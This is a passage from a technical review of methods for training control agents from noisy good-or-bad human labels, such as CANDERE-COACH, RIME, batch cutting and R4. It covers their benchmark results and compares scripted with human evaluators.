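*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* avoids estimating the rates. It builds on peer loss, which rewards a prediction for matching its own label and penalises it for matching a label drawn at random from another example. If p and q are constant, noise multiplies the average of this objective by the label signal and does not change which prediction is best. But peer loss adds little to policy gradients on whole runs, because subtracting another run's verdict has the same average effect as subtracting the usual baseline.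 *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), which repairs individual labels on actions, instead assumes that the share of wrong labels is known and that errors in both directions are equally likely.

### Learning one person's error rates together with the policy

No published method appears to learn a policy and one person's p and q together using only verdicts on whole trajectories. Chatterji and colleagues come closest, since their learner has to estimate the unknown weights on a trajectory's features φ(τ), but their formula has no separate error rates.

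A natural extension would be to add the forward correction to that formula and fit the weights and both error rates together. The features provide information that the overall share of "good" labels does not. If the worst runs get "good" labels 10% of the time and the best runs get them 80% of the time, the fitted curve levels off at 0.1 and 0.8, which gives p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. The learner would need runs at both extremes, so it could not estimate q early in training, when it has no clearly good runs.

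Even with plenty of both, the estimate depends on having the right features. Suppose φ records only the pole's angle, and the person also rejects runs in which the cart hits the end of the track. If that happens in a fifth of the runs that balance the pole perfectly, "good" labels level off at 80% although the person made no mistakes. The fitted model would give q = 0.2 and discount the labels that could teach the agent to stay on the track. A more flexible model that reads the whole trajectory could find the pattern, but it could also fit random mistakes as if they were part of the person's standard. Checking some of the rejected runs by hand would distinguish random mistakes from a missing feature and start a calibration set.

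## Finding, dropping or reversing suspect labels

Another group of methods looks for the individual labels that are probably wrong, which an error rate alone can't identify, and limits their influence on training. Many rely on the observation from supervised learning that a neural network trained on partly wrong labels tends to learn the regular patterns first and memorise the exceptions later. Early in training, a label that the network predicts badly is therefore more likely than average to be a mistake.

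### CANDERE-COACH

*CANDERE-COACH* adds a detector of this kind to Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH that uses each label on a single action as the weight in a policy-gradient update. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a classifier trains on a small set of correct labels. It learns to predict the probability that a given action in a given state is "good".
2. The agent acts, and at regular intervals the evaluator labels its latest action good or bad. The algorithm stores these labels.
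3. The algorithm draws a batch of stored labels and computes the loss of each one, −log P, where P is the probability the classifier gave to that label. If the classifier thought an action had a 5% chance of being good, a "good" label has a loss of 3.0 and a "bad" label a loss of 0.05.
4. It keeps the labels with the smallest losses. If 30% of labels are wrong, it keeps 70% of the batch.
5. It reverses the labels with the largest losses, up to a number set in advance.
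6. The policy and the classifier both train on the kept and reversed labels.

Step 4 requires a known share of wrong labels, and the method assumes that this share stays constant. It also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and that each action in each state has only one correct label.

The tests used a scripted evaluator that labelled an action good if a trained expert policy would have chosen it, then flipped some labels at random. They limited the number of labels to 1,000 for balancing a pole on a cart and 5,000 for landing a spacecraft. In the third task, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door.

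| Wrong labels | Pole | Key and door | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Little better than Deep COACH | Little better than Deep COACH | Lands successfully; Deep COACH does not |
| 30% | Learns well; Deep COACH is unstable | Better than Deep COACH | Better than Deep COACH, which does not land successfully |
| 40% | Learns, but unstably | Better than Deep COACH | Better than Deep COACH, but falls short of a successful landing |

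Deep COACH received the same correct labels at the start, so those labels alone do not explain the gap. But the detector depends on them. In the pole task, the full method needed 20 correct initial labels to outperform Deep COACH when 30% of the later labels were wrong, and 25 when 40% were wrong. It used 12 in the key task and 150 in the spacecraft task. These labels included the expert's own choices, so the classifier had examples of good control before the agent achieved any. When the initial labels were as unreliable as the later ones, the method still did well at error rates of 10% and 20%, but began to do worse at 30%.

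The classifier also has to keep training. In the pole task with 30% wrong labels, a classifier trained on only 25 initial labels and then fixed became less accurate as the agent reached new states. The labels it accepted were about 70% correct, no better than the unfiltered labels. When the classifier kept training on the labels it accepted, about 95% of them were eventually correct. With 40% wrong labels, continued training helped less, and the share of correct labels fluctuated.

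Filtering matters mainly when labels are scarce. With no limit on the number of labels, plain Deep COACH slowly learned to balance the pole even when 40% of the labels were wrong, because random flips average out.

#### With one label per run

In the pole task, the agent often returns to similar states, so the classifier can compare many labels on nearly the same action. Whole runs, however, rarely repeat. A run of the cart has 200 steps of five numbers (four for the state and one for the force), and a network given all 1,000 numbers can easily memorise a wrong label on one run. A detector for whole runs would therefore need a short description of each run, such as the pole's largest angle in the last three seconds, and its accuracy would be limited by that description.

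A wrong decision also costs more, since reversing a correct label on a run misleads the agent about 200 actions instead of one.

The share of wrong labels would also change as the agent improves. For the cart's evaluator, it rises from 11% to 18% as the agent's success rate goes from 10% to 80%, and the typical mistake changes from a false "good" to a false "bad". A filter that always removes the same fraction of labels, regardless of verdict, would remove the wrong number and would not focus on the verdict with the most mistakes.

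### Dropping or reversing

Suppose 30 of 100 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 30 labels, of which 24 are wrong. It has missed 6 mistakes and flagged 6 correct labels.

- Reversing the flagged labels repairs 24 and spoils 6. With the 6 missed mistakes, 12 of 100 labels are now wrong.
- Dropping the flagged labels leaves 70, of which 6 (8.6%) are wrong.

Reversing the flagged labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong. Dropping them lowers the error rate whenever wrong labels are more common among them than in the whole set, which here means more than 30% of them.

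Dropping suspect labels leaves a cleaner but smaller set. If the remaining errors are random and the agent succeeds about half the time, n labels with error rate ε are worth about n(1 − 2ε)² correct ones. By this measure, the original 100 labels are worth 16 correct labels, the 70 left after dropping are worth 48, and the 100 after reversing are worth 58. Reversing is better when at least 20 of the 30 flagged labels are wrong, and dropping is better otherwise.

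In the CANDERE-COACH experiments, reversing suspect labels helped. A version that only dropped them did not outperform Deep COACH on the spacecraft task when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong, or on the key task when 40% were wrong.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) drops some suspect pairwise comparisons of segments and reverses others, with a separate threshold for each. Its reward model predicts each answer. If the model's loss on correct answers never exceeds a small ρ, it gives the opposite answer a probability of at most about ρ, so a wrong answer must have a loss of at least about −log ρ. For example, if the largest loss among trusted answers was 0.1 in the last round, the basic threshold is about 2.35. RIME adds some tolerance, which shrinks during training, because new behaviour makes the losses of correct answers fluctuate. It keeps answers whose loss is below the resulting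 threshold, reverses those the model gave a probability below 1 in 1,000, and drops the rest.

Cheng and colleagues switched the two thresholds on and off, with a scripted evaluator that gave 30% wrong answers:

| Treatment of suspect answers | Walking robot (score) | Pressing a button (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 483 | 26% |
| Reversing only | 492 | 35% |
| Dropping only | 693 | 51% |
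| Both | 741 | 80% |

Most of the gain on the walking task came from dropping suspect labels. Each figure is an average of five training runs that varied widely, so the increase from 693 to 741 could be luck, though the increase from 51% to 80% is less likely to be. The result fits the arithmetic above, where reversing is worthwhile for the few labels that are almost certainly wrong and dropping is safer for the other suspect labels.

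Neither dropping nor reversing suspect labels works if most labels are wrong, because the detector then learns the mistakes as the pattern. Real people can get most labels wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human comparisons for two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, and found that 55% and 60% of the answers contradicted the hidden reward. Some of these answers may reflect a different standard rather than a mistake, and a filter cannot distinguish the two.

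### Voting before ruling anything out

A learner can also limit the damage from wrong labels without deciding which ones are wrong. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the set of all reward functions that a neural network can represent. Each comparison of two segments contradicts the functions that rank the pair the other way. If the learner discards every contradicted function, the set shrinks quickly, but a single wrong comparison permanently eliminates the true reward function.

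Hypothesis-space batch cutting therefore collects comparisons in batches, usually of ten, and discards nothing until the batch is complete. Each candidate function gets one vote for every answer it agrees with. In a batch of N answers, a candidate survives if its votes number at least

(1 − γ)N, rounded down,

where the conservativeness level γ is the largest share of wrong answers that the user expects in any batch. With γ = 0.2, a candidate needs 8 votes out of 10. If at most two answers are wrong, the true reward function gets at least 8 votes and survives, whichever two they are.

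A learner that requires a candidate to agree with only six of the ten answers in a batch needs many more comparisons to get rid of bad candidates than one that requires all ten. A candidate that ranks pairs at random agrees with all ten answers about once in 1,000 batches, with at least eight in 5% of batches, and with at least six in 38%.

A network can represent too many reward functions to list, so the algorithm keeps a sample of 16. After each batch, it adjusts them by gradient descent until they satisfy a smoothed version of the voting rule for all batches so far, then removes any that still fail the exact rule. It asks the evaluator only about pairs on which the 16 functions split with at least five on each side. A planner then chooses actions by simulating their consequences and scoring them with the average of the 16 functions, so these experiments tested the learned reward without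 training a policy on it.

One of the tasks was to swing up a pole on a cart, as in the running example. The baseline learned its reward in the same way as PEBBLE, without any protection against wrong answers. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Wrong answers | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, baseline | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
| Cart and pole, batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 |
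| Walking, baseline | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
| Walking, batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |

With the true reward, the planner scored 149 on the cart task and 473 on the walking task. Batch cutting therefore lowers the score little or not at all when all the answers are correct, and when 30% are wrong it keeps most of the performance that the baseline loses.

The conditions favoured the method, however, because the program flipped a random selection of answers within each batch and Xie and colleagues set γ to the true error rate. A person's mistakes would not be spread so evenly. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of batches of ten contain more than two mistakes, and the method would keep the true reward function through ten such batches only about once in fifty attempts. A higher γ allows for more mistakes in a batch. On the walking task with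 20% wrong answers, setting γ to 0.3 made little difference to the result, but setting it to zero made it much worse.

With good-or-bad judgements, each candidate would need a threshold as well as a reward function to vote on whether a trajectory is good. If the evaluator is lenient, wrong "good" labels and wrong "bad" labels would also need separate allowances.

### The same vote applied to a policy

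*RoDiF* applies the voting rule directly to a policy, without a reward function. The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a movement for a robot arm. The arm can already do its task in several ways, and the labels indicate which way people prefer.

The method compares whole trajectories, but spreads each comparison over all their steps. It assumes that every action in the preferred run was better than the action at the same step of the other run. A policy agrees with a comparison at a given step if, relative to the original policy, it has raised the probability of the preferred run's action more than that of the other. The training loss is

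L = −log σ( Σ votes − ν(1 − γ)MT ),

where M is the number of pairs, T the number of steps, ν a constant close to 1, and each vote a smooth number between 0 and 1. Once the votes comfortably exceed the required total, the loss is nearly flat. The policy then has little to gain from fitting the comparisons it still disagrees with, many of which are presumably wrong. Ordinary preference training keeps pushing on every one.

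The table shows how often the arm used the preferred way of doing each task in simulation:

| Task | Before training | 0% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Push blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sort blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Align a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stack blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

Wrong comparisons made little difference on most tasks, although γ was adjusted to the error rate on the first two. It stayed at 0.45 on the other three.

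The experiment gives little evidence about wrong verdicts on whole runs, because the researchers added the errors to comparisons between runs. They first sorted whole runs into winners and losers, which amounts to a binary verdict on each run, and then paired every winner with every loser. In the obstacle task, 20 winners and 20 losers gave 400 pairs. With 20% of the pairs reversed, each winning run still wins about 16 of its 20 comparisons, so the correct verdict on nearly every run is easy to recover. A person who misjudged one winning run would reverse all 20 of its comparisons, leaving none to contradict the mistake.

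### Limiting the influence of any one label

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives each comparison its own adjustable correction, which can account for an answer that the reward model doesn't fit. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction keeps most corrections at zero. In a logistic model, the gradient of an answer's loss with respect to the score normally has size 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability of that answer. With a penalty of λ per unit of correction, the correction becomes nonzero once 1 − P exceeds λ and limits the gradient to λ, so a surprising label still affects training, but less than it otherwise would.

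Bukharin and colleagues prove that this method recovers the true reward and identifies the wrong labels as data accumulate, if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. A steady error rate of 10% does not meet this condition.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses feedback that is closer to verdicts on whole runs. After every run, the learner receives one bit indicating whether the run was better than a fixed reference run. For the cart, a person could compare each new run with the same recording of a barely acceptable one. The probability of a "better" label is a logistic function of a weighted sum of d known features. An adversary sees each label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels in N runs.

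A flipped label does most harm when the run is unlike earlier ones, since few other labels can contradict it. The learner therefore computes how unfamiliar a run is before seeing its label. If z is the difference between the run's features and the reference run's, the unfamiliarity is

u = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z),

where Σ summarises the features of earlier runs, much as in Chatterji and colleagues' exploration bonus. The label then gets the weight min(1, χ/u), which limits the influence of any flipped label to a constant χ. The learner also widens its margin of uncertainty by χC to allow for the worst case.

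Ni and Lai's objective is the average return over the worst share α of runs, which matters when occasional disasters are costly. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average. If the learner knows the transition probabilities and rewards are on a fixed scale, the regret is at most about

(d/s) · √(N/α) + dC/(sα),

where s is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible scores. For α = 1, the second term stays below the first as long as C is less than √N. In 10,000 runs, that allows 100 wrong labels, or 1%. The cart's evaluator would make between 1,000 and 2,000 mistakes. If C grows in proportion to N, so does the bound, and it no longer guarantees that the agent improves. The theorem therefore protects against rare sabotage and not against routine carelessness. This is the price of allowing an adversary to choose the worst labels to flip, since random flips at a steady rate only slow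 learning down. Caring about bad runs raises the price further: with α = 0.1, the cost of each flipped label is ten times as high.

The learner also has to know an upper limit on C. Ni and Lai tested the method on a simulated two-step task with nine possible policies, 6,000 runs and 20 flipped labels. Under four kinds of attack, its regret averaged about 2,600 to 2,700, roughly half that of a version that weighted all labels equally. A learner that ignored the flips could have even lower regret over those 6,000 runs, because it explored less. With 80 flips, however, that learner's range of plausible rewards excluded the true one at some point in every trial.

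### When the surprising label is right

All of these methods discount labels that disagree with the learner's current predictions, and the labels for the first successes in training disagree most. If a classifier has been trained on almost nothing but failures, a correct "good" label has a large loss, just like a mistaken one.

When the cart's agent succeeds in only 10 of 100 runs, 9 of the person's 17 "good" labels are wrong, so reversing all 17 would reduce the number of errors from 11 to 10. But every run would then be labelled "bad", and the agent would have nothing to learn from. The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of a filter when one kind of label is rare.

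Voting has the same problem. If a batch contains nine failures and one success, all labelled correctly, a candidate that classifies every run as a failure gets nine votes out of ten and survives with γ = 0.2. Evaluator-level trust weights avoid singling out rare labels because they are based on a person's whole record, but they cannot correct one person's occasional mistakes.

Tests with non-random errors suggest that how well a filter works depends on the kind of mistake. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) gave RIME scripted comparisons in which the wrong answers fell on the pairs its reward model was least sure about. With 30% wrong answers, the simulated cheetah scored 182, compared with 473 when the errors were random. But on the walking robot, the targeted errors did less harm than random ones (498 against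 363).

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do not filter labels. RIME came first in 6% of the cheetah settings, 37% of the walking settings and 44% of those with a four-legged robot. One of four equally good methods would come first 25% of the time, so filtering looks harmful on the cheetah but mildly useful on the other two. When the learner knew which kind of pair the evaluator tended to get wrong, giving those pairs less weight worked better than RIME. Knowing where a person is likely to err therefore seems to help more than getting better at detecting surprising labels.

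Some methods partly protect rare labels. RIME accepts labels with larger losses early in training. Ni and Lai's learner gives less weight to labels on unfamiliar runs, but it also seeks out such runs, so the person has more chances to label a real success as good.

If the person is still available, the simplest protection is to show them the suspect runs again. Rewatching the 17 runs labelled "good" would take less than three minutes. If the person's mistakes are independent, they would confirm about 6.4 of the 8 real successes and 0.9 of the 9 failures, so 88% of the confirmed "good" labels would be right, compared with 47% of the original 17. Rewatching would not catch a failure that the person cannot see, because they would label it "good" both times.

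## Tests on control benchmarks with scripted and human evaluators

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated robots, with a program in place of the person. Three sets of tasks are common. The standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator include making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run and a one-legged "hopper" hop. The DeepMind Control suite also runs on MuJoCo, but it gives every step a reward between 0 and 1, so a run of 1,000 steps scores at most 1,000. In Meta-World, a simulated arm does jobs such as opening a drawer, and the usual score is the share of attempts that succeed.

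A trial with good-or-bad labels goes like this:

1. The researchers choose a task that already has a reward function and hide that function from the agent.
2. A script adds up the hidden reward over a run or segment, and calls it good if the total exceeds a threshold. This is the true label.
3. The script changes some of the labels according to an error model.
4. The agent learns from the labels until it has used up a fixed budget, and often keeps practising afterwards.
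5. The researchers score the final policy on the hidden reward, so an agent that has learned to exploit the evaluator's mistakes gets no credit for it.

Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, follow this pattern but use comparisons and numerical ratings instead of good-or-bad judgements. Every 10,000 training steps they freeze the policy and average its score over ten test runs, and they repeat each training run five times. They also train an agent on the hidden reward, which gives a rough upper limit on performance.

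*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) uses scripted hidden rewards that depend on earlier events in the run as well as the current state, because a person who watches a run remembers its beginning. It labels each whole trajectory with its total return rather than a good-or-bad judgement.

### Where the threshold falls

The threshold determines how many runs are truly good, and so how much can be learned from the labels. Suppose that only 1% of early runs pass and the budget is 100 labels. More than a third of the time, none of those 100 runs will pass. The cart's evaluator (p = 0.1, q = 0.2) would still call about ten of them good.

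The table shows how much information one label gives about whether the run was truly good:

| Truly good runs | Accurate evaluator | Cart's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.40 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.14 bits |

With the cart's evaluator, a label is about 20 times as useful when half the runs are good as when only 1% are. A study can therefore make the same error rates look harmless or very damaging by changing the threshold for a good run.

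A fixed rule such as "half of the maximum reward" has very different effects on different tasks. In the data that Muslimani and Taylor collected with a random policy, steps earned at most 0.007 out of a possible 1 on Cheetah-run and at most 0.3 on Walker-walk, so every early run on both tasks would count as bad under such a rule. On Quadruped-walk, single steps earned anything from 0 to nearly 1.

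Their remedy is to give 50,000 steps from a random policy the lowest possible reward and train the reward model on these before asking for any feedback, which avoids using labels on behaviour that is almost certainly bad. They added this to four comparison-based methods on nine tasks. It significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and made no significant difference in the rest. The same approach should work with good-or-bad judgements, where it amounts to labelling the random behaviour "bad" without asking the evaluator.

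Another remedy is to rate failures on a finer scale. In experiments with simulated ratings, Kharyal and colleagues divided Walker-walk returns below 100 into eight classes for the first 40 ratings, and later merged these into three. A person who can only say good or bad would instead have to lower the threshold for "good" at first and raise it later, which brings all the problems of a moving standard.

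Experiments on fixed datasets avoid imbalance between rating classes by selecting which trajectories to include. In some of their tests, Kharyal and colleagues draw the same number of trajectories from each class. This is easy with a scripted evaluator because every trajectory's return is available to it. With a human evaluator, the experimenter would need the person's labels before balancing the dataset.

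### Binary labels with a mixture of errors

Kim and colleagues published the closest match to this protocol in July 2026. They used scripted verdicts on 50-step segments, with their own versions of the five B-Pref errors. They aim to serve many users of, for example, powered leg braces with only a few policies, because a manufacturer cannot validate a separate one for each customer.

The experiments used 30 simulated users on four MuJoCo tasks. Each user scored a segment by a weighted average of three features, such as stable posture, steady direction and the right speed, and called it good if the score exceeded 0.5. The weights differed between users. Each user labelled 50 segments on Hopper and Walker2d, and 100 on HalfCheetah and Ant. The segments came from a mixture of random, medium and expert behaviour in a ratio of 1:2:2, so the labels did not depend on how far an agent's training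 had progressed.

The method, PREC, works as follows:

1. A network learns to predict how the state changes after each action. It uses no labels at this stage, so wrong labels cannot affect it.
2. Each group of users gets a reward model built on that network. The average predicted reward over a segment, passed through the logistic curve, gives the probability of a "good" label.
3. Each user joins the group whose model best predicts that user's labels.
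4. Each group's model trains on its members' labels. Other users' labels count for 5% as much, which keeps a small group from overfitting.
5. After eight rounds of steps 3 and 4, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy per group.

Even noisy labels can show which group a user belongs to. If a user's 50 labels typically have a probability of 0.7 under one model and 0.6 under another, the whole set is about 2,000 times more likely under the first.

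The final score is how well each user's policy meets that user's own standard, without errors. With correct labels, three or five groups gave the best results on every task, both on average and for the worst-off 30% of users. This largely held when the errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels. Kim and colleagues plot the scores under noise but do not tabulate them. They do give numbers for a test of the method's components, averaged over versions with two, three and five groups:

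| Task | Full method: all users / worst-off 30% | Without steps 1 and 4's additions: all users / worst-off 30% |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 / 0.574 | 0.786 / 0.555 |
| Ant | 0.468 / 0.165 | 0.413 / 0.132 |
| Hopper | 0.766 / 0.585 | 0.680 / 0.564 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 / 0.481 | 0.482 / 0.188 |

The reduced version has neither the pretrained network nor the 5% weights. Its results on Ant contain a mistake, because the reported geometric mean of the users' scores (0.421) is higher than their ordinary mean (0.413), which is impossible. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, removing only the pretrained network reduced performance slightly more than removing both, so the effects of the two additions are not additive.

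#### Which error does most harm

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the five kinds of error, because it draws one at random for each label and reports no score for each kind. The borderline error causes about half of the changed labels in the mild setting but only about a third in the strong one, so nearly all of the increase comes from the other four. Because the strong setting changes both the number of altered labels and the mixture of errors, a drop in score between the two settings would not show which change caused it.

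In separate tests on comparisons, Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers did more harm than skipped or tied ones. They also tried label smoothing, a simple defence that trains the reward model towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. It barely helped on a walking task with 500 comparisons, 10% of them wrong. Smoothing makes the model less confident in every label but does not identify which ones are wrong.

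#### One person's labels

Kim and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each user, as in the single-evaluator case. On Hopper, they varied the budget from 10 to 500 labels per user. With 10 to 50 labels, the individual models did much worse than the group models. The individual models improved steadily with more labels, with or without noise, and had the highest average score at 500.

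Sharing labels may explain most of the groups' advantage. If 30 users form three equal groups and give 50 labels each, every group's model learns from 500 labels, the same number at which the individual models overtook the groups. A lone evaluator will therefore probably need hundreds of segment labels on a task like Hopper. An evaluator who judges whole trajectories could need more, because each label covers more actions that could have earned it.

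### Do scripts stand in for people?

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run, once using a script's comparisons between pairs of segments and once using people's. The script always preferred the segment with the higher hidden reward. For the human labels, 50 people compared each pair, and the majority answer became the label. The study had 2,033 participants from 46 countries.

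Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and received 100 usable comparisons in each of ten rounds, the last at step 190,000. The scores below are fractions of what an agent earned when trained on the hidden reward, averaged over ten repetitions:

| Task | Up to the last round: people / script | After the last round: people / script |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
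| Run | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The script was a good substitute for a human evaluator until the feedback stopped. Agents trained on the script's labels then continued to improve more than those trained on human labels, especially at standing. A researcher who tested only with the script would have greatly overestimated how well the final policy performs when a person gives the feedback.

Random mistakes can hardly explain the gap. If each person erred independently on 20% of pairs, a majority of 50 people would fail to reach the right answer on about two pairs in a million. Agreement between people also rose during training, from poor (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) to moderate (0.45), while their labels became less useful for raising the hidden reward. People may have been judging something the reward does not measure. The "walk" the agent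 learned from them was a run, with both feet off the ground at times.

Early in training, human labels led to higher scores than the script's labels. Metcalf and colleagues had people and the script label the same first batch of clips, trained a reward model on each set of labels, and then trained the agents for another 20,000 steps. With human labels, the agents scored 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 on stand, walk and run, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 with the script's. The two sets of labels matched on only 71%, 75% and 58% of pairs. One likely reason is that people often called two clips equal, while the script never did. When two walkers flail on the floor, one nearly always has a slightly higher reward, but the difference may be meaningless.

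Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most gave worse results than choosing pairs at random on two of the three tasks. After the first round, the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave 0.55 on stand and 0.56 on walk, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 random pairs. On run, the pairs with the most agreement did slightly better than random ones. The pairs with the least agreement did worst on all three tasks. Judgements of clear cases are more reliable, but a reward model trained only on them learns less about borderline cases.

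Older results on Atari games suggest that human labels are modestly less useful than scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues found that human comparisons often did about as well as a set of scripted comparisons 40% smaller. If random flips were the only cause, the human error rate would be about 11%, since (1 − 2 × 0.11)² is roughly 0.6. But Christiano and colleagues also suspected disagreements between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling, which a flip rate does not describe.

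Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected crowd labels for 30 control tasks because they thought scripted teachers were unrealistically expert. They cite earlier work in which scripts and people often disagreed, but agents trained on the crowd labels performed competitively with agents trained on carefully designed rewards. Disagreement with a script is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy trained on human labels will perform.

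#### How often researchers test with people

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding language models and purely theoretical work. They report that fewer than half tested their algorithm with people other than the authors. They list 22 studies with such participants and 23 without, but one study appears in both groups. Counting it once gives 21 or 22 out of 44, so "about half" is safer. Of the studies with outside participants, only 41% included non-experts.

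In one user study, 12 people trained a simulated cart to swing up a pole and balance it, much like this report's running example. Each person made 48 comparisons of two-second clips for each of two methods. The method that pretrains on random behaviour performed about equally well with human and scripted comparisons. The participants had received detailed advice, including to prefer the clip in which the pole swings higher even if neither run is going well. This advice helps with the backswing problem, but it also makes people judge more like a script.

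### What people do with a rating scale

Kharyal and colleagues developed R4, a method from January 2026 that learns from ratings without needing thresholds between the classes. For each update it draws one trajectory from every class, predicts their returns and ranks them. It then reduces the loss

L = (1/n) · Σ (rank − rating)²,

where n is the number of classes and both ranks and ratings run from 0 to n − 1. A smooth approximation to ranking lets gradient descent adjust the reward model. If three trajectories have ratings 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

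With two classes, this amounts to comparing a run labelled "good" with a run labelled "bad" and asking the model to rank the first higher. Random mistakes then do less damage than one might expect. Suppose the cart's evaluator labels runs from an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. About 46% of such pairs contain a truly good and a truly bad run in the right order, and only 1.3% have them in the wrong order. In the rest, both runs are truly good or both truly bad. Correct pairs outnumber reversed ones by

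(1 − p)(1 − q) / (pq) = 36 to 1,

whatever the success rate. Pairs of the same kind still add noise, and the arithmetic assumes random errors.

Kharyal and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of classes. With noisy ratings, the loss is smallest when each trajectory's rank equals its average rating, so the learned order is right if better trajectories get higher ratings on average. For verdicts with fixed error rates, this condition holds whenever the label signal is positive. They do not account for the effect of drawing trajectories by their noisy class.

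In a test on balancing a double pendulum, R4 with 80% of its ratings wrong did about as well as the method of White and colleagues with 10% wrong. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each wrong rating was off by only one class, up or down with equal probability, so the average rating of a trajectory in a middle class did not change. With good-or-bad labels, an 80% error rate would turn most labels into their opposites.

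R4 usually outperformed four other methods on six DeepMind Control tasks when the simulated ratings were correct. However, the evidence for some of the claimed differences is weak. On Walker-walk, R4 scored 737 and the best comparison-based method scored 627, with a reported p-value of 0.005. The corresponding test on the whole learning curve, which has one value per training run, gives p = 0.65. The first test seems to have counted several evaluations of the same agent as independent.

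#### The user study

Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate clips from two MuJoCo tasks. Seven rated Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target, and six rated Hopper. Each Reacher clip was a complete 50-step run, so this is one of the few studies with human judgements of whole trajectories. The Hopper clips lasted up to 200 steps because 50 had proved too short to judge. The researchers trained on 100 ratings per person for each task.

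The participants chose their own scales, and all of them used between 4 and 12 classes, although the instructions offered a two-point scale as one possibility. People apparently want to say more than "good" or "bad" when they can, but the instructions may have encouraged finer scales by also describing several levels of quality.

Some people used a rating class only once. Each R4 update includes a trajectory from every class, so a trajectory that is alone in its class enters every update, while one in a class of 30 enters one update in 30 on average. A single careless rating at the end of the scale can therefore affect training far more than one in the middle. With good-or-bad labels, the same would be true of the first "good" label in a long series of failures.

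The average final returns on the hidden reward were:

| Task | R4 | Method of White and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (closer to zero is better) | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences were significant, and Kharyal and colleagues describe the gap between human and simulated ratings as small. On Reacher, though, the agents trained on people's ratings did worse by the hidden reward than the clips those people had rated, which had an average return of about −13. This may be partly because people often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns, so they were not judging by the hidden reward alone.

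Participants who completed a workload survey reported that rating took little effort, with an average score of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The first three participants had finished before the survey existed.

### Asking for a verdict or waiting for one

In all of these studies, the researchers decided which behaviour a person would judge. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when people choose for themselves when to judge. In the experiment, 44 people sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a robot fetched and carried for them. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether the robot had kept enough distance from others.

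Of the 44 people, 21 saw the question after every third crate the robot delivered, and the other 23 could open it whenever they liked. Their labels were binary but covered recent behaviour during a continuing task rather than whole trajectories, and no policy was trained on them.

| | Robot asks | Person volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |

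Coroiu and colleagues judged the labels' value by how well they matched the sense of safety that people reported afterwards. Volunteered verdicts matched it more closely, with a difference in slope of 1.0 (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). There was also weak evidence that volunteered verdicts varied more with how close the robot had come to colliding with the person. Neither mental workload nor the time spent on each verdict differed credibly between the groups.

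The shares of thumbs-up help explain why fewer labels could be more useful. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.6 thumbs-down per person when the robot asked, and 1.2 when people volunteered. Another "good" adds little information when almost every answer is "good", just as another "bad" adds little early in training.

The design probably exaggerated the difference. The robot asked for a verdict just after finishing a delivery, when people may have felt satisfied with it, and it always stopped before a collision, so in a sense it always kept enough distance. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also excluded four people who gave no verdicts, and people are presumably more likely to give none when they aren't prompted.

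Volunteered verdicts give a biased estimate of the success rate because people choose which runs to judge. Labels skipped out of boredom also bias the estimate. A practical compromise would be to let people volunteer verdicts, but also ask them about a few randomly chosen runs and use only those answers to estimate success and error rates.

### Why scores cannot be compared across studies

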